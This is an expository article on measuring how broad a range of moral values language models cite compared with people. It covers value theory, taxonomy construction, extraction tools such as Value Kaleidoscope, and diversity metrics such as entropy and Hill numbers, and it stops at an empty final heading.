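# How Widely Language Models Range over Moral Values Compared with People

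## Moral values, stated reasons and what breadth means

When people explain a moral judgment, they appeal to values such as honesty, family, fairness or the freedom to run their own lives. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make and explain moral judgments, and many people now ask them for advice. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) found that models draw on a narrower set of moral values than people do when they justify their verdicts on everyday dilemmas. They also found that models reproduce the spread of human verdicts only where people largely agree with one another.

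Russo and colleagues give an example of such a dilemma from an online forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly: "AITA for not paying for my brother's graduate school?" (AITA stands for "Am I the asshole?"). In five invented replies, everyone agrees that the writer did nothing wrong, but their reasons differ. The first person says that the money belongs to the writer, who may spend it as they like. The second thinks that a grown man should pay for his own degree. The third expects that such a large gift would damage the siblings' relationship. The fourth points out that the writer has small children to provide for. The fifth says that nobody paid for the other siblings' studies, so this brother has no claim to special treatment.

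All five reach the same verdict, but each appeals to a different value: autonomy, self-reliance, harmony, parental responsibility or justice. Counting only the verdicts would show complete agreement. People can also share a value but reach different verdicts. A sixth person could appeal to harmony and disagree with all five, saying that refusing was wrong because it would harm the siblings' relationship.

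### Values and rationales

In these comparisons, a moral value is anything a speaker treats as a reason for or against an action. Psychologists usually define values more narrowly. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defined them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. By his definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. The broader definition suits short written reasons better, because one comment about a brother's tuition shows what its author cited on that occasion and very little about what guides the author's life. The list of values that Russo and colleagues use includes punctuality and convenience. Few philosophers would call these moral values, but under the broader definition they count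 when somebody offers them as reasons for a verdict.

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes values, which are goods or ideals people pursue, from rights, which are claims people have on others, and duties, which are obligations people owe. In this scheme, the parent's answer about small children would probably be a duty. The paper also records whether each consideration supports an action, opposes it, or could do either. For example, if someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, the friend's well-being supports the lie and honesty opposes it.

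A rationale is the written reason a person gives for a moral judgment. Researchers study rationales because verdicts reveal little about values. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) warned survey researchers that inferring a person's values from their opinions on particular matters is risky, because several values may lie behind any one opinion. The five answers about the brother are an example of this problem.

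A rationale shows what a speaker says, but the speaker's judgment may have had another cause. The person who praises self-reliance may simply dislike the brother. The same caution applies to models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models and found separable patterns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Strengthening or weakening these patterns shifted the models' moral outputs in predictable ways. So a model may well represent loyalty internally yet seldom mention it in its rationales, and a short list of values there is evidence only of what the model writes.

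### Pluralism, monism and relativism

Value pluralism is the view that there are several distinct moral values, which do not reduce to one another or to some higher value. Monism is the view that there is only one ultimate value. A monist who thinks that only well-being ultimately matters can accept all five answers about the brother, but will hold that autonomy and harmony matter only so far as they make lives go better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) therefore distinguishes two kinds of pluralism. Foundational pluralists hold that values are plural at the most basic level. Non-foundational pluralists hold that values are plural in everyday choices, but allow that one deeper value may explain them all. Almost everyone accepts at least the non-foundational view.

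One argument for foundational pluralism starts from regret. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret the option they gave up. Someone who rightly saves money for their children instead of paying for their brother's degree may still be sorry that he never took it. If the two options were just larger and smaller amounts of a single good, it is hard to see why anyone would reasonably regret taking the larger amount. Pluralists, in turn, have difficulty explaining how anyone compares values that have nothing in common.

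Researchers can count values without settling this dispute. A speaker who mentions a dozen values may believe that all of them serve happiness in the end. But the dispute does point to a practical problem with counting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "well-being" seems to name one thing but may be shorthand for a group that includes pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. A researcher who files these under one heading will count one value where a researcher who separates them will count three.

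People sometimes confuse pluralism with relativism, the view that no moral system is more correct than another. Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, rejected the idea that a choice between kindness and concentration camps is like a choice between coffee with milk and coffee without. He thought that the number of values a human being can pursue is finite, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26", and that people can understand why others pursue values they do not share. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, says more generally that pluralists, unlike relativists, accept rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist can say that autonomy and family ties both bear on the tuition question, that the colour of the brother's hair does not, and that one of the two verdicts is mistaken. Berlin also believed that values are objective, but the Stanford entry treats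 pluralism as independent of any particular theory about the status of morality.

### Where a list of values comes from

To compare speakers, researchers need a list of values for sorting the reasons speakers give. They can use a list that psychologists have already drawn up, or build one from the reasons themselves.

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach published an influential ready-made list of 36 values in 1973: 18 desirable end states, such as salvation or a world at peace, and 18 ways of behaving, such as being honest or logical. Respondents rank each set of 18 by importance. Rokeach's list is only loosely theory-driven, though people often describe such lists that way. According to Schwartz, Rokeach had no theory of what kinds of value there are. He gathered candidates from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, then reduced them to a set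 with as little overlap as possible. Schwartz later objected that the list leaves out tradition and power.

Schwartz's own list does start from a theory. He reasoned that every society has to cope with three things: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of people with one another, and the survival of groups. From these he derived ten types of value:

- power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation
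- self-direction, which covers independent thought and choosing one's own goals
- universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature
- benevolence, which is concern for the people one is close to
- tradition, conformity and security.

Conformity, for instance, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others and disrupt the group. Schwartz placed the ten types around a circle, with compatible types side by side and conflicting ones, such as achievement and benevolence, on opposite sides. By 1994 he had data from 25,863 respondents in 97 samples from 44 countries to test the scheme. He described the borders between neighbouring types as convenient decisions about where one fuzzy set ends and the next begins.

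Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, is narrower because it concerns only morality rather than everything people live for. Its proponents hold that a few innate psychological systems underlie moral intuitions across cultures. The original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (which some researchers call sanctity). In 2023 the theory's developers split fairness into equality and proportionality, and they regard liberty as a strong candidate for another foundation. The theory describes how people moralise and does not recommend any of the foundations. Yu and colleagues describe a rival monist view in psychology, which holds that moral judgments largely reduce to perceptions of harm.

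The other approach is to begin with what people and models write. Russo and colleagues used software to extract value phrases from thousands of rationales and then grouped the phrases into 60 categories. Such a list can include considerations that no theorist would have put on a questionnaire, such as respect for other people's time. But it also depends on the source texts and the tools used to process them, so a different forum would probably yield a different list. The two approaches can also be combined, as when Schwartz encouraged his collaborators abroad to add values they felt his survey had missed.

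The number of values counted depends on the list used. On the list of 60, the five answers about the brother contain five values. On Schwartz's list they contain four, because autonomy and self-reliance both fall under self-direction. The first answer, that the money is the writer's to spend, has no obvious place on the original list of moral foundations unless liberty is added. Russo and colleagues treat loyalty, forgiveness and responsibility as separate categories, while Schwartz treats all three as forms of benevolence. Comparing how many values two speakers use is therefore meaningful only when the same list is applied to both.

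### Asking a model more than once

To collect many human opinions on a dilemma, a researcher asks many people, but may get different answers from a single language model by asking it the same question many times. The answers can vary because the model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw that begins a sentence about family rather than one about money can change the rest of the answer.

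Temperature is a setting that changes how random the draw is. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* gives the standard formula. If $p(x)$ is the model's own probability for token $x$, then at temperature $t$ the software draws from

$$p_t(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_{y} p(y)^{1/t}}$$

where the sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains, a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, higher temperatures bring them closer to equality, and a temperature of 0 makes the choice deterministic. Suppose that a model is about to name a value and gives "autonomy" a probability of 60%, "family" 30% and "fairness" 10%. At a temperature of 2 these become about 47%, 33% and 19%. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 0 the model names autonomy every time. The order of the three never changes. Raising the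 temperature makes the less likely values more frequent, but it cannot make "fairness" the favourite.

The available evidence suggests that raising a model's temperature has a limited effect on how widely its answers range, although none of it concerns moral rationales directly. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models rated emotions as people from Chile, Mexico and the United States would, at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Higher temperatures mostly changed the format and length of the replies, while the ratings stayed largely stable. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, with a small change to another sampling setting, reduced the diversity of meaning in a raw model's outputs by 11% on average. One stage of post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduced it by 62%.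 At very high temperatures, the text eventually stops making sense.

Researchers also cannot always adjust the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user supplies. Researchers can still question such a model repeatedly, but they have to accept whatever variation its maker has built in.

### Three meanings of breadth

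In this field, breadth means how many values a speaker or group mentions and how evenly those mentions are spread across them. It can describe one answer, many answers from one speaker, or the answers of a group, and a speaker who is broad in one of these respects can be narrow in another.

Suppose a model answers the tuition question 100 times and mentions autonomy, care and respect every time. Suppose 100 people also answer it, each mentioning only one value, but together they mention 20. The model has the wider range within a single answer (three values against one), but the people have the wider range across all the answers (20 against three). Both comparisons are correct, but either one alone would mislead a reader about how the model and the people differ.

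The range of one speaker's repeated answers is easy to measure in models but hard to measure in people, who remember their first answer and tend to repeat it. Most comparisons therefore set repeated answers from one model against single answers from many people. Russo and colleagues did this, drawing as many answers from each model as they had human judgments for the dilemma. The result cannot show that a model is narrower than a person, because the commenter who believes in self-reliance might well say "self-reliance" every time if asked about the brother 100 times.

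The comparison is still worth making because one model answers a very large number of people, who might otherwise have asked friends, relatives or a forum and heard different reasons from different advisers. If the model gives nearly all of them the same few reasons, that variety is lost, even if each reply is as rich as a friend's. A crowd is the right standard for measuring this loss, and a model meets it when its answers vary in the same proportions as people's answers, which researchers call distributional pluralism.

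Russo and colleagues acknowledge that users often receive a single reply, so a model could match the range of people's views perfectly over 100 answers and still give each user only one point of view. They suggest that a model might set out several moral perspectives in one response, an approach known as Overton pluralism. A test of that approach would have to measure the range within each answer.

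## Extracting values from text and building a taxonomy

To compare how widely people and models range over values, researchers first use software called an extractor to find the values in the rationales that people and models give. Some extractors assign categories from a fixed list. Others return value expressions, which are short phrases such as "emotional well-being of your brother". Researchers then have to group these expressions into a taxonomy, a fixed set of value categories, so that "emotional well-being of your brother" and "emotional well-being of Michael" count as one value. Errors in extraction or grouping can make a person's or model's range of values look broader or narrower than it is.

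Researchers commonly extract values from text with word dictionaries, language models that follow a written instruction, or models trained for the task. Russo and colleagues based their main comparison on Value Kaleidoscope, a model of the third kind.

### Word dictionaries

The simplest extractor is a list of words, each filed under a moral foundation such as care or loyalty. Software counts how many words in a text fall under each foundation. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used one such list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, to study how six models explained whether a witness should report a crime. In one rationale, OpenAI's o3-mini predicted that people would not report their best friend for burglary. Three words matched the dictionary: "loyalty" and "betraying" under loyalty, and "illegal" under authority. The rationale scored 67% for loyalty and 33% for authority.

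This method takes little computation, and anyone can check why a text got its score. But it ignores context. The words that matched in this study include "company" and "player" under loyalty, and "refuse" and "willing" under authority. "Protective" counts as care but "protect" counts as authority, while "betray" counts as loyalty but "betrayal" counts as fairness. "Respect" is an authority word, so a comment saying that the brother should respect the writer's choice would score for authority, although the point is closer to autonomy. The method also ignores negation, so "you owe him no loyalty" would score for loyalty.

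The average rationale contained fewer than six matching words, so one doubtful match could shift its score by about 17 percentage points. Sanctity words appeared only about once in a hundred rationales, and the researchers dropped that foundation from the analysis. They worried that longer answers would contain more moral words simply because of their length. As a check, they ran the same rationales through Mformer, a classifier trained to estimate the probability that a whole text expresses each foundation, and found similar patterns.

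A comparison with people gave mixed results. Four annotators labelled 80 of the scenarios with the foundations that applied. The models' loyalty scores correlated positively with the annotators' labels (about 0.7), but their care scores correlated negatively (about −0.54). Because the annotators labelled the scenarios and not the models' rationales, the negative correlation could mean that the models weigh care differently from people or that the dictionary measures care badly.

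The newer extended Moral Foundations Dictionary scores more than 3,000 words by how likely they are to reflect each foundation. Russo and colleagues used it in a side experiment, adding up the scores of matching words in the rationales for each dilemma. Graded scores reduce the problem of doubtful words, but they still ignore context. Dictionaries also have only five or six categories, which limits their use for studying breadth. A commenter who cites privacy, punctuality and animal welfare may get the same score as one who mentions harm three times.

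### Prompted language models

A language model can read whole sentences, so it can in principle tell "you owe him no loyalty" from an appeal to loyalty. The researcher instructs the model, for example, to mark which of the five moral foundations a text expresses, and the model returns a list of answers. Two papers by the same pair of researchers tested how well this works and came to opposite conclusions.

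In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) found that prompted models missed much of the moral content that people had marked in tweets and Reddit comments. A much smaller model they had trained on labelled examples did better. A month later, in *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), they found that prompted models missed an average of 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for human coders. The models more often marked moral foundations that were absent (16.1% against 10.1%).

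The main difference was in how the researchers decided which foundations a text expressed. In the earlier paper, a foundation counted as present if any one coder had marked it, so the model could be scored as missing a foundation that a single coder had marked by mistake. In the later paper, the researchers used a statistical method that estimates how often each coder overlooks a foundation or marks one wrongly, and then calculates how probable each foundation is for each text. The table shows how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 missed a foundation in the same collection of 17,885 Reddit comments under each standard.

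| Foundation | Claude, if one coder's mark is enough | Claude, if coders are weighted by reliability | Average human coder, weighted standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% | 56.5% |
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% | 42.4% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% | 40.9% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% | 52.4% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% | 55.4% |

Neither standard is clearly right. Accepting every mark counts coders' mistakes as correct. The weighted standard may make the model look more accurate than it is, because the calculation included the model's labels as if it were another coder, and each comment had only three or four human labels. Skorski and Landowska describe a commenter who called it "immoral and extremely disrespectful" for a therapist to reveal things to a man's wife, who was the therapist's friend. None of the human coders marked any foundation. Claude marked all five, including sanctity,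 on the grounds that the commenter treated confidentiality as sacred. The coders probably missed something, but Claude also seems to have marked more than the comment expressed. The researchers asked an independent expert to review a selection of posts where models marked much more moral content than people did, and the expert agreed with the models in most cases.

People often disagree about which values a text expresses, even with only five categories to choose from. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from coin tosses, trained coders of tweets and Reddit comments scored between 0.52 and 0.83, depending on the moral foundation. Crowdworkers who labelled news articles scored between 0.33 and 0.44. A score of 0.33 means that two people gave the same answer about two-thirds of the time. Current models are much stronger than the 2025 models in these tests,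 but researchers still have to choose which human labels to use as the standard.

A prompted model can also name values in its own words. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a set of 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, each with two options and their benefits and drawbacks. They asked it to state the core value behind each option in one to four words and briefly justify its answer. For a woman choosing between moving to a city and staying in a small town, it returned "fulfillment" and "stability". It returned 2,288 distinct values across all the dilemmas.

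Two of the researchers checked 800 of these answers, and both accepted 92% of them. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.833 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). However, they read GPT-4o's answer and its justification before judging, and they judged only whether the value was appropriate. Someone who hadn't seen the answer might have named a different but equally appropriate value. GPT-4o also had to give exactly one value per option, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This would be a serious flaw in a study that measured how many values a single answer contains.

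### How Value Kaleidoscope works

Sorensen and colleagues built Value Kaleidoscope by training small models on the output of a large one. They started with 1.3 million queries typed into the public demo of Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts, and filtered them down to 31,000 situations, such as "Gambling with my boss". For each situation, they asked GPT-4 for "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", together with rights and duties. GPT-4 also wrote the explanations and the labels for support and opposition.

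The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has about 218,000 entries: 98,000 values, 49,000 rights and 72,000 duties. A situation has about three values on average, and many recur, so there are only about 4,200 distinct ones. Sorensen and colleagues used this dataset to train models of several sizes, the default one with 3 billion parameters, to generate such entries, judge their relevance, say which way they point and explain them. Given a new situation, the system works in three steps:

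1. It generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties.
2. It gives each candidate a relevance score and discards those below a threshold.
3. It goes through the rest in order of relevance and drops any that are too close in wording or meaning to one it has already kept.

About eight entries remain on average. People who compared these lists with GPT-4's slightly preferred Kaleidoscope's, choosing the default version 55.5% of the time.

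Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the relevance score predicts what GPT-4 would list, which may differ from what people find relevant. In the training data, a value was "relevant" if GPT-4 had listed it for that situation and "irrelevant" if it came from a different situation. To test the score, the researchers asked 18 people about each of 700 entries. The correlation between the model's score and the share of people who found an entry relevant was better than chance but weak, between 0.25 and 0.31 depending on the model's size.

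Sorensen and colleagues also had crowdworkers check a tenth of ValuePrism, with three workers judging each entry. All three rated 91% of the entries good. Each worker approved 97% of entries on average, so all three would have approved about 91% even if their rejections had been random (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.91). Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was accordingly only 0.04. Sorensen and colleagues correctly note that kappa is often low when nearly all ratings are the same. The check shows that the workers found few entries bad, but it gives little evidence that they agreed on which ones.

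Evidence on whether the lists leave anything out is also mixed. The same crowdworkers suggested a missing value, right or duty only 0.35% of the time. In a separate survey covering 100 situations, 613 Americans from varied backgrounds personally agreed with 81% of the entries but reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. Many of those who reported one did not say what it was, or wrote something that was not a value, right or duty.

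### From situations to rationales

All of these checks concern whether a value is relevant to a situation. Russo and colleagues used Kaleidoscope for a different task, adapting it to output only values and running it on every human and machine rationale in their study. In their July 2025 preprint, they described it as a classifier for extracting values, rights and duties "from text", but the published version omits this description.

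Listing the values relevant to a situation differs from extracting the values someone has cited. A good list for the tuition dilemma should include both autonomy and family, whatever anyone says about it. If someone comments, "It's your money, spend it how you like", a good extraction should include autonomy but not family, which the commenter never mentioned.

If Kaleidoscope treats a comment as a situation, it may add considerations that the commenter did not mention or that they rejected. It can produce a long list from very little text. For "someone cuts me off. i honk ten times", it returned courtesy, respect for others, safety, harmony, three rights and two duties, including a duty to express displeasure. Researchers could use the support and opposition labels to separate the values a commenter endorses from those they reject, but Russo and colleagues do not separate them in the value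 counts they report.

Neither version of the study compares Kaleidoscope's output with people's readings of the same rationales, so its error rate on this task is unknown. There is some reason to expect errors, because trained models usually do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Skórski and Landowska measured this with their classifier, using the probability that it scores a text containing a foundation above a text without it (guessing gives 0.5). On new Reddit comments, this probability was between 0.83 and 0.90 when the classifier had trained on Reddit comments, and between 0.75 and 0.82 when it had trained on tweets. Going from descriptions of situations to arguments about them is arguably a bigger change than going from tweets to Reddit comments.

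Restricting the output to values could also skew the comparison. More than half of the entries in ValuePrism are rights or duties. Someone who writes "it's your money" is asserting a right, and someone who writes "you have kids to feed" is pointing to a duty. Kaleidoscope may restate these as values, and the final taxonomy does contain property and parental responsibility. But if some are lost, the loss will be greater for whichever group, people or models, talks more about rights and duties.

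Other trained models are closer to what the task requires. *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues, 2023) used one that classifies whether a text supports a value statement, conflicts with it or does neither. Such a model can detect that a writer rejects a value, but it finds only the values that researchers test for, and its results depend on how they word the statements. For example, it classified the answer "God is moderately important to me" as conflicting both with the statement that God is very important to the speaker and with the statement that God is irrelevant. A researcher who tested only one of these statements would draw a misleading conclusion about the speaker.

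### From 3,783 expressions to 60 values

Kaleidoscope returned 3,783 different value expressions from the rationales. Russo and colleagues reduced them to a taxonomy in several steps, some automatic and some manual.

They first used an OpenAI model to turn each expression into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Expressions with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can measure how far apart two expressions are. They then grouped the expressions using agglomerative clustering, which starts with each expression in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until it reaches a chosen stopping point. This produced 73 clusters.

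A common measure of how well such clusters hold together is the silhouette score. For one expression, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for the whole clustering is the average over all expressions. A score near 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart. At 0, a typical expression lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative score means that it is closer to a neighbouring cluster than to its own. The 73 clusters scored 0.09. An expression with that score is only about 9% closer to its own cluster than to the next one. According to the preprint, this was the best score Russo and colleagues obtained, and the published paper describes the clusters as having low semantic coherence. Low scores are common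 for short phrases, which seldom fall into neat groups, but a score like this means that the taxonomy depends heavily on the corrections that came afterwards.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made the first corrections by naming each cluster, removing redundancies and moving expressions to clusters whose names suited them better. Five student research assistants then reviewed the result. They were allowed to merge clusters, split them and move individual entries, and were told that there were no right or wrong answers. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

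That agreement is limited evidence that the taxonomy is reliable. The assistants were told the job would take an estimated 30 to 45 minutes. Reading all 3,783 expressions in 45 minutes would mean reading 84 a minute, so they probably judged most clusters by their names and a few examples. They also all started from the same machine-made draft, which would have pushed them towards similar answers. Agreeing on 60 names is also easier than agreeing on where each of the 3,783 expressions belongs, and the paper gives no agreement figure for those placements.

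The published list also contains only 59 values, although its caption gives the total as 60. Honesty is missing, even though the paper's results put it among the ten most common values for both people and models. Protection, prosperity, emotionality and self-care also appear in the results but not in the list. Adding all five would bring the total to 64, so the list and the results probably come from different versions of the taxonomy. The results may still be correct, but nobody can reproduce the counts from the list as printed.

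### A hierarchy of values

Chen and colleagues grouped their 2,288 values differently, using a method from an Anthropic study of values in conversations with Claude. It produces several levels, from very specific values at the bottom to a few broad ones at the top. For example, "perseverance in love" belongs to "loyalty in relationship", which belongs to "commitment", which belongs to "benevolence and connection".

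The researchers choose the number of levels $L$ and the number of categories at the top, $n_{\text{top}}$. A formula then sets the number of categories at each level in between, so that every level is smaller than the one below it by the same factor:

$$n_l = r \times n_{l-1}, \quad r = \sqrt[L-1]{n_{\text{top}} / n_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of categories at level $l$, $r$ is the shrinking factor and $n_{\text{base}}$ is the number of values at the bottom level. With 2,288 values, four levels and four top categories, $r$ is the cube root of 4/2,288, or about 0.12. The formula gives about 276 categories at the second level, 33 at the third and 4 at the top.

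At each level, the software creates embeddings of the items and groups them by k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres among the items, assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. GPT-4o then names each group, and the names become the items for the next round. Afterwards, the researchers improved unclear names and merged categories whose names were identical or very similar, ending up with 175, 33 and 4 categories. If they followed the formula exactly, merging removed about 100 of the 276 categories at the second level, so the clustering had evidently produced many near-duplicates.

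To check the hierarchy, two of the researchers independently sorted 458 of the original values into the four top categories. They agreed on 423, and the hierarchy put 96.7% of those in the same category as they did. This checks where individual values ended up, so it is a more direct test than the one Russo and colleagues report for their taxonomy. It is also easier to pass, because it has only four broad options and excludes the values the two researchers disagreed on. It does not show whether the 175 or the 33 lower-level categories are sound.

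Chen and colleagues observe that their top categories closely match the four broad groups into which Schwartz sorts his ten types of value. They take this as a sign that the framework is coherent. The similarity in content is interesting, but they had set the software to produce four categories, so the matching number is not informative.

A hierarchy helps measure breadth mainly by letting researchers count values at more than one level. With a single list of 60 values, they cannot tell whether a difference between people and models would remain if similar values were grouped into broader ones.

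### How the method could favour one side

A taxonomy that splits values finely can make people seem to hold a wider range of values than a model when they only use a wider range of words. The published list has separate entries for care, nurturing, consideration, thoughtfulness and sensitivity, and for autonomy, freedom, individualism and self-reliance. If five commenters all urge the writer to be kind to the brother but word it differently, their comments could fall into five categories. A model that makes the same point five times may well use the word "care" every time, which would put all five responses in one category.

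Fine distinctions can also make the models' range of values look wider. Care, compassion and well-being are three of the models' most common values in the Reddit study, and they overlap a good deal. If the list merged them, the models' range would look even narrower. Determining which effect is larger would require recounting the values on a coarser list.

Extraction errors could also bias the comparison in either direction. Kaleidoscope was trained on GPT-4's prose, so it may extract values more accurately from other language models' tidy explanations than from forum comments full of slang and sarcasm. Errors on the comments would scatter people's values across the taxonomy and make people look more varied. But if Kaleidoscope tends to add the same stock values to every text, people and models will look more alike than they are.

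A rough calculation suggests that random extraction errors alone could not explain the reported gap between models and people. In the Reddit study, the ten most common values make up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Suppose that people were really as concentrated as the models, and that the extractor misread some of their comments and spread those mentions evenly over all 60 values. To lower the top-ten share to 35.2%, it would have to misread about 71% of the mentions, which would make it close to useless. Smaller errors could still change the size of the gap, and the calculation does not cover the problem of near-synonyms, which is systematic rather than random.

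GPT-4o-mini, one of the ten models being compared, also named the clusters and moved expressions between them. Its names may fit the distinctions that models draw better than the ones people draw. For example, forum users often advise "not letting people walk all over you." A person might file this under self-respect, which is not on the list, while a model might file it under autonomy. If many distinctive human reasons are placed under headings that models use often, people's range of values will look narrower than it is, and the true gap will be larger than the reported one.

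### What would settle it

The most useful check would be to have people read a sample of rationales, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one, and mark every value the writer offers as a reason. Researchers could then calculate how often the extractor misses a value and how often it adds one, separately for human and model texts. The separate figures matter most because an extractor with a good average could still be much worse on forum comments than on models' prose. Researchers should also report the error rates under more than one rule for combining the readers' marks, because the results for Claude changed so much depending on the human standard used.

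Another check would test whether style affects which values are extracted. Researchers could rewrite human comments in the style of a language model, and models' rationales in the style of forum comments, while keeping the reasons the same. If the extractor then returned different values, it would be responding to the style.

Russo and colleagues could address the problem of near-synonyms without collecting new data. They already had GPT-4 assign their 60 values to six moral foundations for one experiment, so they could recount people's and models' values using that shorter list and lists of intermediate length. They could also ask people who have not seen the machine-made names to group a sample of the expressions from scratch. If people still used a wider range of values than models on all of these lists, neither near-synonyms nor model-written labels could explain the difference.

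## Turning breadth into a number

Once researchers have sorted the values in a set of rationales into a taxonomy, they need a formula to measure how wide a range those values cover. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the wildlife of two forests, and most of the formulas below come from their work. A value corresponds to a species, a mention to an individual animal, and a dilemma to a habitat.

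The simplest measure is the number of different values, which ecologists call richness. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found that most papers measuring variety in this way just report the number of categories. But a count gives the same weight to a value that comes up once as to one that comes up a thousand times. In a collection of 51,776 human judgments, a lone comment about punctuality would add as much to richness as all the comments about autonomy.

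### Top-ten share

Let $p_i$ be the share of all mentions that goes to value $i$, with the values numbered from most to least common. The top-ten share is

$$T_{10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i$$

The top-ten share is the percentage of a speaker's value mentions that go to the ten values they mention most. On a list of 60 values, it ranges from about 17%, if the speaker uses all of them equally, to 100%. It is easy to understand, but it changes only when mentions move between the top ten and the rest. Two speakers can both have a top-ten share of 80%, even if one divides it equally among ten values and the other gives 71% of all mentions to autonomy.

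Researchers also have to say whose top ten they mean. In one passage, Russo and colleagues say that the models' ten most frequent values make up 35.2% of people's mentions, but in their published percentages, 35.2% is the total for people's own top ten. The two lists differ by one value (people's has freedom where the models' has responsibility), so the models' ten must make up between 33.1% and 35.2% of people's mentions. The difference hardly matters here, but it could be large for groups whose top tens overlap less.

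### Entropy and the effective number of values

Shannon entropy uses the whole distribution. It measures how uncertain someone would be about which value a randomly chosen mention names:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose comments on the tuition dilemma contain ten mentions: four of autonomy, three of parental responsibility, two of justice and one of harmony. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.28. If every mention named autonomy, the entropy would be 0. If all four values were equally common, it would be $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Moving a mention from a common value to a rarer one raises the entropy as long as the first value is still at least as common as the second after the move.

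The figure depends on the type of logarithm. With logarithms to base 2, the same ten mentions have an entropy of 1.85. Normalised entropy removes this problem by dividing by the maximum for a list of $K$ values:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\ln K}$$

The score depends heavily on the choice of $K$. The ten mentions score 0.31 if $K$ is the number of values in the taxonomy (60), but 0.92 if $K$ is the number of values that came up (4). The second version measures only evenness, so a speaker who mentions just two values, equally often, gets a perfect score.

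Entropy also has a misleading scale. Jost (2006) points out in *Entropy and diversity* that a habitat with 16 equally common species is, in the ordinary sense, twice as diverse as one with eight, yet their base-2 entropies are 4 and 3. For 16 and eight equally common values on a list of 60, the normalised entropies are 0.68 and 0.51. Every doubling of the range adds 0.17, so a small difference in normalised entropy can mean a large difference in breadth.

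Jost's remedy is to ask how many equally common species would produce the same entropy. For values, this is the effective number of values:

$$D = e^{H} = K^{H_{\text{norm}}}$$

The ten mentions about tuition have an effective number of 3.6, slightly below four because the speakers used four values unevenly. Effective numbers can be compared as ratios, and *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which applies the measure to factual claims made by language models, treats a model with twice the effective number as twice as diverse. The two speakers with a top-ten share of 80% have very different effective numbers. If both spread their other mentions evenly over the remaining 50 values, the first has an effective number of about 23 and the second about 6.

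### The inverse Simpson index

Another effective number gives more weight to common values:

$${}^2D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two mentions, chosen at random with replacement, name the same value. For the tuition comments it is 0.30, so the inverse Simpson index is 3.3. Because the shares are squared, a value with 1% of mentions adds only 0.0001 to the sum. The index therefore mainly reflects how far a few common values dominate, and rare values have little effect on it.

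Richness, the exponential of entropy and the inverse Simpson index all belong to one family, the Hill numbers:

$${}^qD = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The formula gives richness at $q=0$ and the inverse Simpson index at $q=2$. It is undefined at $q=1$, but it approaches the exponential of entropy as $q$ nears 1. According to Jost, only the $q=1$ limit weighs every species exactly by its frequency. Lower values of $q$ favour rare species, and higher values favour common ones.

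The choice of order $q$ can change which group ranks as more diverse. *Measuring diversity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) compares surveys of a Caribbean coral reef from 1996 and 2005. The later survey found three fewer species, but at orders of 1 and above its effective number was two to three species higher, because the corals were more evenly distributed. Both rankings are valid, and Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the effective number for every $q$. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, recommend reporting at least orders 0, 1 and 2. Researchers who compare people and models on a single measure may miss such a reversal.

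### What the published percentages imply

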